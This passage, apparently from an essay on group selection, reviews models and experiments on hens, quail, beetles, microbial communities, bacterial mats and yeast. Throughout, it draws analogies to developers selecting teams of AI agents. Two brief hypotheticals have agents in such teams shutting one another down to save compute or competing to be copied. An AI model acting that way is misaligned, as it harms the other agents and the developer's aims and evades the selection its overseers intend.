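All these models keep the number of groups constant, so the population as a whole can neither grow nor die out. Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* and found that defectors can help cooperators survive.

In their model, each group has a fixed stock of resources, which its members use up as they reproduce. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators. When the resources are gone, the group splits at random into two. At each time step, there is a fixed chance that one group dies, and the more cooperators a group has compared with the others, the less likely it is to be the one that dies. Since at most one group dies at a time, each group is safer when there are more groups. Fast-growing defectors use up their group's resources sooner, so groups split sooner and multiply, which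 protects cooperators too. A stronger cooperative trait alone could not save populations heading for extinction. They also needed defectors that reproduced faster.

The effect depends on how groups die. When a group's risk depended only on its own composition, defectors made no difference to whether cooperators survived. Babajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that a constant number of deaths is an extreme case, but argue that many populations come close to it, because predators and other dangers strike mainly at the edge, and the share of a population at its edge shrinks as it grows. A simulation of a biofilm, a layer of bacteria held together by proteins that only the cooperators make, gave similar results without assuming a strictly constant number of deaths.

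This complicates the idea that a good whole must suppress its defectors, because these defectors contribute growth. A developer who removed every fast-copying agent from her teams might lose a benefit she hadn't thought to measure. The shadow remains, though, because it concerns how well a population does once its size is stable.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The threshold depends on the rarest groups in the population, those with almost no defectors. In an infinite population, the share of defectors in these groups can be arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. If even a small fraction of groups has no defectors, θ and the threshold are both 0, and any selection between groups is enough for cooperation to survive. If every group starts with at least a few per cent of defectors, θ is infinite and no strength of selection between groups is enough. The two-group example was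 of this second kind, since even its better group had 20% defectors.

Assuming infinite groups often makes cooperation look harder than it is, because finite groups can lose all their defectors. A group of ten has either no defectors or at least 10%, and its last defector may die by chance. This is how cooperators take over groups in Traulsen and Nowak's model, and why small groups help them.

Leaving out mutation has the opposite effect. A pure group stays pure only if none of its members mutates and no defector joins from outside. One defector is enough for defection to start spreading, and in a group of billions of dividing cells some mutation is almost certain. So a threshold of zero does not guarantee that cooperation will last in a real group that has to survive for a long time.

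Exact copying may be the most important assumption, because it prevents groups from ever becoming more cooperative. Real groups often reproduce by splitting, which can separate cooperators from defectors. If a group of eight with six cooperators splits at random into two groups of four, there is a 43% chance that one of the new groups has no defectors. For a group of 80 with 60 cooperators, the chance is about one in 13 million. Splitting can therefore restore groups without defectors when groups are small, and a bottleneck of a single cell produces a uniform group every time. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) likewise reports that when splitting is more random, groups differ more and cooperation increases.

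Small new groups can lack members they need. Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli (2021), in *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*, consider groups of microbes in which several species depend on each other. A tiny daughter group is likely to leave behind the cheaters, but also a species that the others need. A team of AI agents with different skills could likewise lose skills it needs if its developer rebuilt it from copies of one member.

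The models also let every group compete equally with every other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that earlier models all do this, including those of Traulsen and Nowak and of Luo. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and neighbours tend to be alike, a cooperative group will mostly face other cooperative groups and gain little from cooperating. But spatial structure can also help cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* examines a game in which selection at both levels works against cooperation if there is no such structure. When the study added it, some cooperation survived under nearly every reproduction rule tested.

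A further assumption is that each individual always cooperates or always defects. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016) lets individuals adjust their contributions to what others in the group contribute. Cooperation became stable even under strong selection within groups. Defectors could not exploit individuals with the winning strategy, who contributed fully when grouped together and so helped their group in conflicts with other groups.

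Flexible behaviour could also let a group reach the best mix of cooperation and defection, which groups of fixed types miss. If all members are identical and each cooperates three-quarters of the time, the group in the earlier example earns the full 2.125. Because they all defect equally often, competition inside the group gives no member an advantage.

How payoffs depend on cooperation also matters. Boza and Számadó (2010), in *Beneficial laggards*, simulated groups of five that hunt together and succeed only if enough members take part, as lions do with large prey. Selection between groups favoured groups with close to the number of cooperators needed, rather than those with the most. When it acted alone on groups fixed in space, the average settled exactly at that number. An individual can gain by joining the hunt when its own effort decides whether the hunt succeeds, so competition within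 groups does not push steadily towards universal defection as it does in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding competition within groups lowered cooperation when groups formed at random, but raised it when they stayed in place.

The basic model gives every group the same rules. Cooney and Mori also let groups with different games compete, with each group passing its game on to its copies. The kind of group with the highest long-run growth rate takes over. When cooperation can survive, that rate is λG(1) − θπ(1). Suppose some groups adopt policing that lowers an all-cooperator group's payoff from 2 to 1.8 but cuts a defector's advantage from 2.5 to 0.5. With θ at 1 and λ at 5, the policed groups grow at 8.5 and the others at 7.5, so policing spreads. With λ at 20, they grow at 35.5 and 37.5, and policing disappears. Selection between groups can favour rules that restrain defectors, but in this example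 it does so only when it is weak enough that reducing the defector's advantage matters more than the lost payoff.

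## Breeding experiments that selected whole groups

A breeder can make some groups multiply faster than others by choosing which ones reproduce, so the effects can be observed as well as modelled. In the usual procedure, described in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, researchers set up many groups, measure a trait of each group, and breed the next generation from those with the highest or lowest scores. If the new groups shift in the chosen direction, selection on groups has worked, at least under laboratory conditions.

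Breeding experiments are the most direct test available, because nobody has to work out from a wild population which groups left more descendants, or why. They are also an easy test for group selection to pass, because a breeder can make selection between groups as strong as she likes and prevent most selection within them. Her success is therefore only weak evidence about what happens without a breeder.

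### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage often peck out each other's feathers, and sometimes kill and eat each other. Egg producers usually limit the damage by trimming the birds' beaks, which is painful. In 1982 William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, began testing whether breeding could solve the problem instead. He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a unit (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Each cage held nine hens, all at least half-sisters.

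| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Muir also kept an unselected line with one hen to a cage, and 9.1% of those hens died. By generation 6, the selected hens, housed nine to a cage, died at about the same rate.

Egg production rose by 160%, mainly because the hens survived about twice as long as before. Their rate of laying rose by about 30%. Selecting whole cages had mostly removed a harm that hens did to each other, which is a more modest achievement than getting them to cooperate.

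Some of the fall in mortality from 68% could have had nothing to do with breeding. The change was fast, with most of the improvement coming by the third generation. The unselected hens lived alone, so they could not show how unselected birds housed in groups would have fared in the same years. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) report in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* that deaths from cannibalism are very sensitive to crowding, light and climate.

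A later trial provided the missing comparison. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, put three stocks in both single cages and 12-hen cages, all with their beaks intact. One was the group-selected line after seven generations, one was the unselected line, and one was a commercial strain. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, give the mortality in the 12-hen cages by 58 weeks of age:

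| Stock | How breeders chose the parents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | No selection | 54% |
| Group-selected | Best family cages | 20% |
| Commercial | Best layers, each tested in a cage of her own | 89% |

Group selection had clearly worked, since the selected hens died at well under half the rate of unselected hens in the same housing. But one in five of them still died, so the 8.8% mortality in the original experiment did not hold in every setting. The commercial hens laid the most eggs of any group when hens were housed alone, but the group-selected hens laid the most in the 12-hen cages.

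### The version most people have heard

A better-known account of these experiments attributes the harm to a different line of hens. In the introduction to ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, David Sloan Wilson says that Muir also bred a line from the most productive hen in each cage. After several generations, only three of nine hens were left in a cage, and they had plucked each other bare. Binghamton University's *Beyond ‘survival’ of the fittest* (2026) repeats the story.

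In Muir's 2014 account, the violent birds instead came from the commercial strain, whose breeders had selected hens for their output in single cages. Muir explains in the interview that the industry had moved its test birds into individual cages because breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg. Picking the best layer within each shared cage would have been difficult for the same reason.

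In the documented version, the commercial breeders tested hens without neighbours, so they didn't reward bullying. A hen's effect on her neighbours made no difference to whether she bred, and that effect got worse, though with a single commercial strain we can't rule out that chance played some part. The popular version is a neat example of within-group selection, in which bullies lay more eggs than their cage mates and so leave more daughters. A developer who scores AI agents one at a time and then puts the winners together in a team is much closer to the commercial breeders than to the breeder in the popular story.

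### Heritable effects on others

Animal breeders explain these results with social genetic effects, the heritable effects that one animal has on the performance of others. A hen's genes affect her own survival, which is a direct effect. They also affect how much she pecks, and therefore how long her cage mates survive. In a group of n animals, each animal has one direct effect and affects n − 1 others, so the total effect of its genes is

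total effect = direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect on each group mate

Suppose a hen's genes add 20 days to her own life but take five days from each of her eight cage mates. Her total effect on the cage's lifespan is 20 − 40, or −20 days. A breeder who looks only at her own survival will choose her, and the next generation will die sooner.

Whether choosing the best individuals backfires depends on how the two effects go together. If animals that do well themselves tend to harm others, and cage mates are unrelated, selection can push the average the wrong way. Ellen and colleagues calculated the expected gain in survival for crossbred laying hens, in which this conflict is strong. The figures are days per generation:

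| | Unrelated cage mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder chooses the best hens | −8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Breeder chooses the best cages | 10.5 | 17.5 | 24.1 |

Selecting whole cages instead of individual hens adds 16 to 19 days, and housing full sisters together instead of unrelated hens adds 13 to 17. The family structure of the cages therefore matters nearly as much as selection on whole cages. With full sisters, even a breeder who selects individual hens makes progress, because a hen that pecks has sisters that also tend to peck, so the genes she carries hurt her own record.

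The conflict does not always arise. In purebred hens, Ellen and colleagues expect all of these methods to lengthen survival. In mink, the animals that bite most also get bitten most, so selecting individuals with few bite marks should make the whole group gentler. For some traits, no form of selection can raise the average. Every fight between two deer has one winner and one loser, so the average deer will win half its fights no matter how the herd is bred.

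Restricting food can also create the conflict. Piles, David and colleagues (2017), in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, studied 6,264 young rabbits in cages of eight. When the rabbits could eat as much as they liked, a rabbit's genetic effect on its own growth was almost uncorrelated with its genetic effect on its cage mates' growth. When they got only 75% as much food, the correlation was −0.5. Piles and colleagues warn that selecting for growth with plentiful food may not improve growth at all when food is short. Good behaviour under one regime is therefore poor evidence of how animals will behave under another.

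### Quail among relatives and strangers

The hen experiment combined selection on whole cages with caging families together. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) varied only which birds shared a cage. They raised quail in cages of 16 and selected for weight at 43 days. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father, and in the other, no two did. Each cage got a fixed daily ration, and a bird that died before weighing counted as weighing zero.

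The breeders ranked individual birds in both lines, using a standard statistical method that combines a bird's own record with those of its relatives. They did not keep or reject whole cages. But relatives in the family line shared a cage, so their records also reflected how the whole cage did, and the method therefore gave some weight to the group.

Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams a round in the family cages. In the mixed cages it rose by 0.13 grams a round, which was not significantly different from zero. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

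The theory of social effects predicts a gap of about this size. When a breeder chooses individuals by their own records, the response is proportional to

r × V(total) + (1 − r) × [V(direct) + (n − 1) × C]

Here r is the relatedness of cage mates, V(total) and V(direct) are the genetic variances of the total and direct effects, and C is the covariance between a bird's direct and social effects. Muir and colleagues put V(direct) at 24.6, C at −1.2, and the variance of the social effects at 1.04. A bird's social effect on each cage mate is small, but it affects all 15 of them, so V(total) is 222.6, about nine times V(direct).

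Among strangers, r is 0 and the expression equals 6.6, because the harm that fast-growing birds do to others cancels most of the gain. Among half-siblings, r is one-quarter and the expression equals 60.6. After allowing for the greater spread of weights when relatives share a cage, the predicted response is about eight times as fast. (This is only a rough check, because the breeders' ranking also used relatives' records.)

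These figures also help explain why Muir's hens changed so quickly. Ellen and colleagues report that the heritable variance in the quail's weight was 135% of the variance measured by weighing them. The figure can exceed 100% because each bird's effect on others is spread over 15 cage mates and barely shows in any one of them. Selection that captures these effects adds them up.

A breeder can also estimate each animal's effect on its own weight (its direct effect) and on that of its cage-mates (its social effect), and select on the sum. Muir tried this with quail in randomly filled cages. After six generations, weight had increased significantly, but it had declined slightly in a line selected on direct effects alone. The gain was smaller than predicted, probably because the estimates of the social effects contained errors. In principle, a breeder can therefore improve groups without selecting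 whole groups, if she can measure how each member affects the others.

Results have been less consistent in less controlled settings. Ellen and colleagues describe a commercial breeding programme that selected individually housed hens by how long their relatives survived in family cages. The line selected for long survival outlived the unselected line by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. Survival data came so late in the hens' lives that breeders could select only weakly. In pigs, one generation of selection on social effects produced no difference in growth, although the pigs with better social effects bit each other less and did less damage to tails. The small contrast between the lines and the experimenters' steps to limit harmful behaviour may have hidden any effect on growth.

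### Wade's beetles

Muir selected cages whose hens laid many eggs. Hens can't lay many eggs if they kill each other, so his criterion happened to require at least some peace within the cage. In the 1970s, Michael Wade had selected groups for their number of adults, a trait with no such requirement.

Wade put flour beetles into groups at random, let them reproduce, and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment, the largest groups became the parents of the next generation of groups, and in another the smallest did. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, which Wade co-wrote, reports that the groups diverged within three or four generations. Ellen and colleagues report that selecting individual beetles to increase the population reduced it instead.

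The lines selected for small numbers evolved cannibalism. The beetles ate eggs, as Binghamton University reports, and altruism played no part in the response. Selection on groups produced the group trait that Wade selected for by making the members more harmful to each other. A developer who keeps the teams of agents that use the least computing time could similarly end up with agents that shut one another down.

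The result also shows why a response to group selection does not prove that it overcame selection within groups. A beetle that eats an egg gets a meal and makes its group smaller, which the experimenter was selecting for, so both levels of selection may well have favoured the same behaviour. Muir had seen something similar as a student, when he selected individual beetles that could survive in groups on very little food. He told ProSocial World that the winners grew fast, pupated first and ate the slower ones. So selection on either groups or individuals can produce cannibals, depending on what the experimenter selects for.

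### Breeding whole communities of microbes

Experimenters can also select on communities of many species, not just groups of one species such as caged hens. William Swenson and colleagues pioneered this in 2000 with soil microbes. The experimenter grows plants in pots, then uses microbes from the pots with the best plants to start the soil communities for the next round. The plants' genes stay the same, so any lasting improvement must come from the microbes. The bibliometric review lists later successes, including communities that help plants tolerate drought or salt and communities that make their leaves greener.

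Here the breeder selects for an effect on something outside the group. The breeder copies a microbial community if its plant did well, regardless of whether the microbes helped or poisoned one another. This is closer than an egg count to what people want from AI agents, because the plant, like a user, is outside the group and affected by what it does.

Selecting communities is difficult because they have no equivalent of the way a chick gets its genes from its parents, which is the same whatever happened in the cage. A community's descendants resemble it only if the new pot ends up with much the same species in much the same proportions. Sampling is one obstacle. If a useful species makes up one cell in a thousand and the experimenter transfers a thousand cells, the species has a 37% chance of being left out.

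The species then compete in the new pot. Suppose one species divides 11 times while another divides ten times. If they start in equal numbers, the faster species will make up two-thirds of the community by then, and 97% after five times as long, whether or not it helps the plant. This is selection inside the whole, and it makes the new community a less accurate copy of the old one, just as the spread of defectors did in the two-group example. Microbes that arrive with water, air or seeds alter the mixture further.

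Competition can also make communities too similar. If every pot settles into the same mixture of species regardless of how it started, offspring will match their parents but also match all the other offspring, and the breeder will have nothing to choose between. Selection on communities needs them to differ and to pass on their differences, and growth within the pots tends to disrupt one or the other. A breeder could avoid this by keeping a pure stock of each species and mixing every new community in the proportions of the best old one, but the proportions would then be inherited only because the breeder had recorded them.

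### What 280 studies add up to

A bibliometric review by Marín, Clark and colleagues gives an idea of how common such results are. They searched the scientific literature up to 2024 and found 2,950 articles. They removed those unrelated to biology or social behaviour, which left 1,829, and then models, reviews and opinion pieces, which left 414. They also excluded 166 articles that described group selection as only a possible explanation, and a second search added 32 articles to the remaining 248. Of the final 280 studies, 180 were experiments and 100 were studies of natural populations. Thirty-two of the experiments were breeding programmes that used group selection, and 13 of the 280 studies concerned whole communities.

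The number is good evidence against the old view that selection above the individual is too rare to bother with, but much weaker evidence about how powerful such selection is. The review counts a study as "support" if it explicitly measured selection at more than one level, even if selection on individuals turned out to be stronger, as it did in ten of the 21 field studies with comparable estimates. Groups also don't have to multiply or die out as units, as long as an individual's reproduction depends on the other members of its group.

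The figure of 280 out of 414 is also not a success rate. The 166 rejected articles were cautious rather than negative, and the reviewers think their search probably missed some studies that found no selection at the higher level. They also left out some studies that would have supported their case, because the authors had avoided the term. This kind of count can't show how often selection on groups beats opposing selection within them. Answering that requires looking at how each experiment controlled the lower level.

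### What the breeder supplied

Muir had nearly complete control over breeding in his hen experiment. He told ProSocial World that he could overcome the theoretical objections to group selection because a breeder decides how large the groups are, who belongs to them and who mates with whom. Hens still competed within the cage, but a hen that drove her cage mates from the food could not gain extra daughters by it, because either the whole family bred or none of it did. By a strict standard, the experiment did not test selection on groups alone, because Muir had also tied each hen's reproduction to her family's.

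Muir also built his groups from relatives. Wade's beetles show that groups can respond to selection without being assembled from families, but Muir concluded from decades of breeding that selecting randomly formed groups "does not work very well", although it at least prevents things from getting worse. Selecting whole families has a drawback too. Few families contribute to the next generation, which increases inbreeding and reduces the variation that future selection needs. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel calculate that a breeder can avoid much of this by ranking individuals and giving the group's performance only 20% of the weight, which in their quail would have produced nearly the best possible response.

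Finally, the breeder kept outsiders away. The pig-breeding company Newsham Hybrids used group selection and, according to Muir, saw very rapid improvements in the animals' wellbeing. The company's later owners got rid of the group-selected lines because, when farmers mixed these pigs with ordinary ones, the group-selected pigs were "a bunch of pacifists who got the crap beat out of them".

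## Laboratory evolution of cell groups

Muir's hens could already reproduce, so he only had to choose which families would breed. With microbes, researchers can start at an earlier stage, with cells that can live alone and groups that cannot reproduce. A bacterium can divide about once an hour, so in a few months researchers can follow cells through many hundreds of generations while groups form, die and replace one another.

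### Mats that float and sink

When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in a vial of still broth, it soon uses up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants then appear that overproduce cellulose, which glues daughter cells together after division. The glued cells form a mat across the surface, where oxygen is plentiful. Making cellulose slows each cell's growth, but no cell could stay at the surface alone.

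Further mutations produce cells that stop making glue. These defectors still get oxygen from their place in the mat, and they grow faster because they put no resources into making glue. As they spread, the mat weakens and eventually sinks.

A sunken mat leaves offspring only if some of its defectors drift off and later mutate back into glue-makers. Defectors could then reproduce the mat, much as eggs and sperm reproduce an animal. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tested this idea by giving mats a life cycle that depended on defectors.

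Each generation began with a single glue-making strain in a fresh vial. After six days, the mat had to be intact and contain some defectors. The researchers moved only the defectors to a new vial, where some had to mutate back into glue-makers within three days. A colony of the most common glue-making type then founded the next mat. A line of mats that failed at any of these steps died out.

In a first trial, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because their mats had not produced enough defectors in time. The researchers then added selection between lines. They divided 120 new lines into 15 populations of eight, and whenever a line died, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. They did this for ten generations, replacing about five of the eight lines in each population every generation.

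A second set of 120 lines followed the same schedule, except that the researchers discarded the defectors and transferred glue-makers at both steps.

| | Defectors used as seeds | Defectors discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Success of lines in founding new mats | Rose | Rose |
| Number of cells in a mat | Fell | Rose |
| Production of defectors by mats | Earlier and more reliable | Later and less frequent |

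Discarding the defectors improved the lines, but selection on individual cells can explain the improvement. Cells that competed better also made more successful mats, so selection between lines added little.

When defectors served as seeds, a line's success instead depended on how readily its cells switched between the two types and was unrelated to how well they competed. Defectors from evolved lines grew no faster than those from ancestral ones, so faster growth, which would give cells more divisions and more chances to mutate, does not explain the increase in switching. Selection between lines is the best explanation. The evidence that these lines improved overall is only moderately strong, since a difference as large as the one measured would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

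The most successful line, whose descendants took over all eight places in its population, had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation had damaged *mutS*, a gene that helps correct errors in copying DNA. One of the genes controlling glue production contains a run of seven identical DNA letters, and without proper correction the cell often adds or drops a letter there. Adding one turns glue production off, and dropping it again turns it back on. When the researchers repaired *mutS*, the line switched more slowly and less reliably.

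### Did the cells lose?

Hammerschmidt and colleagues said the fitness of the lines had become "decoupled" from the fitness of their cells, because line fitness rose while cell fitness fell. Michod and others had proposed that such decoupling was a sign that a new kind of individual was evolving. The decoupling suggests that selection on wholes had outweighed selection on their parts.

Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) reject this interpretation in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*. Their co-authors include Hammerschmidt, Rose and Paul Rainey, who led the original research. They object that the experiment measured the fitness of lines over a full life cycle, but the fitness of cells over only part of one.

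Suppose a mat of type A contains 10 billion cells and leaves one new mat per cycle, while a mat of type B contains 5 billion cells and leaves two. Within a single mat, type A's cells seem to do twice as well. But after ten cycles, one type A mat has led to one mat with 10 billion cells, while one type B mat has led to 1,024 mats with about 5 trillion cells in total. Type B's cells and mats have both doubled in number every cycle. Bourrat and colleagues prove that the long-run growth rates of cells and groups must be equal whenever the distribution of group sizes is stable.

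The cells in the successful lines grew less within each mat, but their descendants were more likely to survive into the next one, so the cells did not sacrifice their long-run fitness. Bourrat and colleagues suggest describing the change as a trade-off between traits, here between growing now and persisting later. They expect the later and more decisive stages of a transition to break such trade-offs, so that a group can improve one trait without losing the other.

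This criticism does not undermine the most important result. Hammerschmidt and colleagues measured switching directly, and it changed in opposite directions under the two life cycles. But the result is no longer evidence that parts gave up their own success for the whole, because a cell whose line died had no descendants. The life cycle had already tied the cell's long-run success to its line's.

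### Reeds in a pond

The researchers supplied that life cycle. This is an example of ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings give groups the properties they need to evolve by natural selection before the groups have evolved any of them. Black and Rainey (2019) modeled this process in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*.

The standard illustration is a pond with reeds. A mat of bacteria can grow around each reed, and the gaps between reeds keep the mats apart, so they can differ from one another. When a mat sinks, its reed becomes free, and cells from a surviving mat may colonise it. The new mat resembles its parent because it grew from the parent's cells. The reeds and the sinking are enough to make the mats vary, reproduce and inherit traits, even though no gene for any of this has evolved.

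In the laboratory, vials take the place of reeds and researchers move the cells. The 2014 design isolates the effect of the life cycle well because both treatments had separate vials, a founding bottleneck and selection between lines. But because both treatments shared these features, the design cannot show that selection between lines would have worked without separate vials and a bottleneck. Selection made the mats better at completing a life cycle, but the researchers had defined the cycle and excluded outsiders from every vial.

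One of these conditions, the separation of groups, mattered a great deal. In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues compared the original treatment with one in which seeds from different lines mixed and competed before founding new mats. Mixing favoured traits that helped cells grow but reduced the group's fitness. The mats were as separate as before, so separating groups for only part of their life cycle was not enough to prevent this.

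A scaffold may later become unnecessary. *Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity* (Chavhan, Dey and Lind, 2023) reports an experiment with *E. coli*, which forms visible clusters in very salty broth and falls apart into single cells in ordinary broth. For 50 days, the researchers started each new culture from a piece of the previous day's cluster and gradually lowered the salt. By the end, bacteria from eight of the ten populations formed clusters without the high salt. When one evolved strain was given access to fresh nutrients, its old clusters produced new ones without anybody transferring them. A group life cycle can therefore continue after the experimenter stops running it, but the experiment did not test whether defectors would then spread.

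### When too few groups die

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, evolved the bacteria with the genetic switch for ten more generations. They compared these bacteria with a version of the same strain whose switch they had disabled by repairing *mutS*. They grew each strain in standard vials and in vials twice as wide, where a mat had to cover a larger surface. Each of the four treatments had 48 lines, in six populations of eight.

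In standard vials, the lines with the switch did so well at first that few died. Their fitness then declined, and by the end their mats collapsed more often than at the start and they were worse at switching. Doulcier and colleagues think the low death rate was probably responsible. With few deaths there was little selection between lines, while cells inside each vial continued to compete, and this eroded the traits that had made the lines successful.

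The cause is inferred, because the experiment did not vary the death rate directly, but the models of competing levels would predict this decline. It suggests that selection on whole systems may have to continue even after their parts work well together. If nearly all of a developer's teams of agents passed her test, she would be selecting very little between teams, and any competition among agents to be copied within a team could gradually undo the earlier progress.

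In the first generation, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the wide vials, compared with three of 96 in standard vials. The lines without the switch nearly died out. All the final survivors descended from a single vial in the second generation, where a mutation in another repair gene, *mutL*, had made switching easier again. Without that mutation, every line in the treatment would have been extinct by the third generation. When Doulcier and colleagues reversed the mutation, most of the improvement disappeared.

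The rescue also did damage, because a cell with a faulty repair system accumulates mutations throughout its DNA. Some of the rescued lines ended with more than 350 new mutations, while lines in standard vials whose repair genes still worked gained about 20. Selection between lines can preserve such a damaging trait as long as the lines that have it die less often.

Many lines also survived or died by chance. In one population without the switch, seven of the eight lines failed in the fifth generation, and the eighth supplied all the replacements. By the end, that line had 11 surviving descendants, but there was no convincing evidence that its bacteria were better adapted than the ancestral strain. A line can spread widely because its competitors were unlucky, so its success alone doesn't show that selection improved anything.

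*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett and Rainey, 2025) reports a larger change in the capacity to switch. The bacterial lines had to alternate repeatedly between making cellulose and not making it, and surviving lines replaced those that failed. According to the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, some lines evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as in the original bacteria. The researchers analysed more than 500 mutations to trace the several steps by which it arose.

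A high mutation rate at this site prepares a line for a future change. Selection between lines could favour it because the same two changes kept recurring, and lines that could not make them died. Rainey calls this the appearance of foresight. There is no reason to think it would extend to a challenge the lines had never faced.

### Snowflakes and clumps

In both treatments, each new mat started from one type of cell, so the mat experiment could not show how much the common origin mattered. Researchers can test this more directly in yeast, because they can make it form groups in two different ways.

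Disabling the yeast gene *ACE2* stops daughter cells from separating from their mothers, which produces branching clusters called snowflake yeast. A branch that breaks off starts a new cluster, and all the cells in a cluster are close copies. Switching on a different gene, *FLO1*, makes cell surfaces sticky. Cells of any ancestry then collide and form clumps, which break up and re-form.

Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, made both kinds of yeast from the same ancestor and evolved 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, or about 700 generations. The yeast grew in 24-hour cycles, which favoured cells that divided quickly. After each cycle, the researchers let a sample stand for five minutes and kept only what had settled at the bottom of the tube. This step favoured large groups because they sink faster.

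They then made one evolved strain from each population compete against its ancestor. Gains during growth mainly reflect selection on cells, and gains during settling mainly reflect selection on groups.

| Change after 24 weeks | Snowflake yeast | Clumping yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Settling speed when grown alone | 1.3 times as fast | 12 times as fast |
| Fitness gain during growth | About 6% | 24% to 30% |
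| Fitness gain during settling | 28% | No clear gain |
| Populations with a clear gain during settling | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

(Pentz and colleagues give two different averages for the clumping yeast's gain during growth.)

Clumping yeast evolved to settle 12 times as fast as its ancestor, but this barely helped it compete against that ancestor, because a sticky cell also sticks to its competitors and carries them to the bottom. Pentz and colleagues measured assortment in the clumps on a scale from 0, where cells group at random, to 1, where they group only with their own type. Five evolved strains averaged 0.06, while snowflake yeast scores 1. If we treat 0.06 as the relatedness in Hamilton's rule, stickiness would need a benefit about 17 times its cost to spread in the clumps.

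Selection on groups still had some effect on the clumping yeast. In five populations that grew without the settling step for eight weeks, clumping became 40% less efficient. The daily settling must therefore have helped maintain or increase stickiness in the main experiment, even though the advantage was too small to measure reliably.

Both kinds of yeast faced the same settling test, and each differed from their common ancestor by one engineered change, so the experiment is unusually good evidence that the way groups form affects how well selection on groups works. The clumping yeast gained more fitness overall, 15% compared with 7%, but mostly by evolving faster-growing cells, so selecting whole groups for their performance did not make the group the main unit that evolved.

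Snowflake yeast has a disadvantage too. A mutant's descendants stay together in a few clusters, so useful mutations are easily lost by chance. Suppose a mutant cell appears at the start of the day and leaves 100 descendants by the evening, in a population where groups contain 50 cells and 1% of groups survive. In snowflake yeast, the mutants fill only two clusters, and there is a 98% chance that neither survives. In clumping yeast, they can spread across 100 clumps, and the chance of losing them all is only 36%. In simulations, snowflake yeast lost 88% of mutations that made a group ten times as likely to survive, though those that lasted beyond the first two rounds took over quickly. Clonal groups let selection act on what is good for the group, but a useful mutation may need to arise many times before it spreads.

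In the 24-week experiment, the size of one snowflake yeast lineage levelled off after eight to ten weeks, which fits earlier evidence that clusters have difficulty growing large when they rely on oxygen from the broth. But Pentz and colleagues describe an earlier, longer experiment that selected for size through 600 rounds of settling. Its clusters became 20,000 times as large as their ancestors and 10,000 times as tough. The cells evolved to pack less tightly and to form larger, stronger bonds. The clusters' branches also became entangled, so a cluster could break only if many bonds broke at once.

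These are real adaptations of the group, and they took 400 to 600 rounds to evolve. But they provide little evidence about how selection on groups affects defectors. Because each snowflake grows from its own cells, a new defector soon ends up in clusters made largely of its descendants, where it has few cooperators to exploit.

### Mixing strangers into the body

Two other experiments changed relatedness in species that already cooperated. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until food runs out. Thousands of cells then gather and build a stalk with spores on top. The stalk cells die, while the spores can start again elsewhere. A defector is a cell that becomes a spore without doing its share of stalk-building.

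In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity in Dictyostelium* (2011), Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues repeatedly mixed the amoebae as they evolved, which kept relatedness within each group low. Defectors evolved that could destroy the group's ability to develop. The researchers also examined lines that had passed repeatedly through a single cell, and concluded that mutation and competition within the group are too weak in such lines for these defectors to spread.

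Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, only one of which could fuse with other individuals and share a body with them. Cooperation remained high in the lines that could not fuse. It fell in every line that could, and their average spore yield dropped to about a third. The mutants responsible invested less in the body but did well when they fused with cooperators.

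Both species had evolved elaborate cooperation long before the experiments, and both lost some of it when relatedness fell. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that low relatedness can undo cooperation, but weaker evidence about how cooperation first arose. Neither was designed to test whether very strong selection between mixed groups could have preserved it.

### Cooperating only when it is cheap

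High relatedness may be less important if cooperating barely reduces the cooperator's own reproduction. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can spread over a soft surface by secreting a lubricant, a behaviour called swarming. Bacteria that don't secrete the lubricant can still slide along with those that do.

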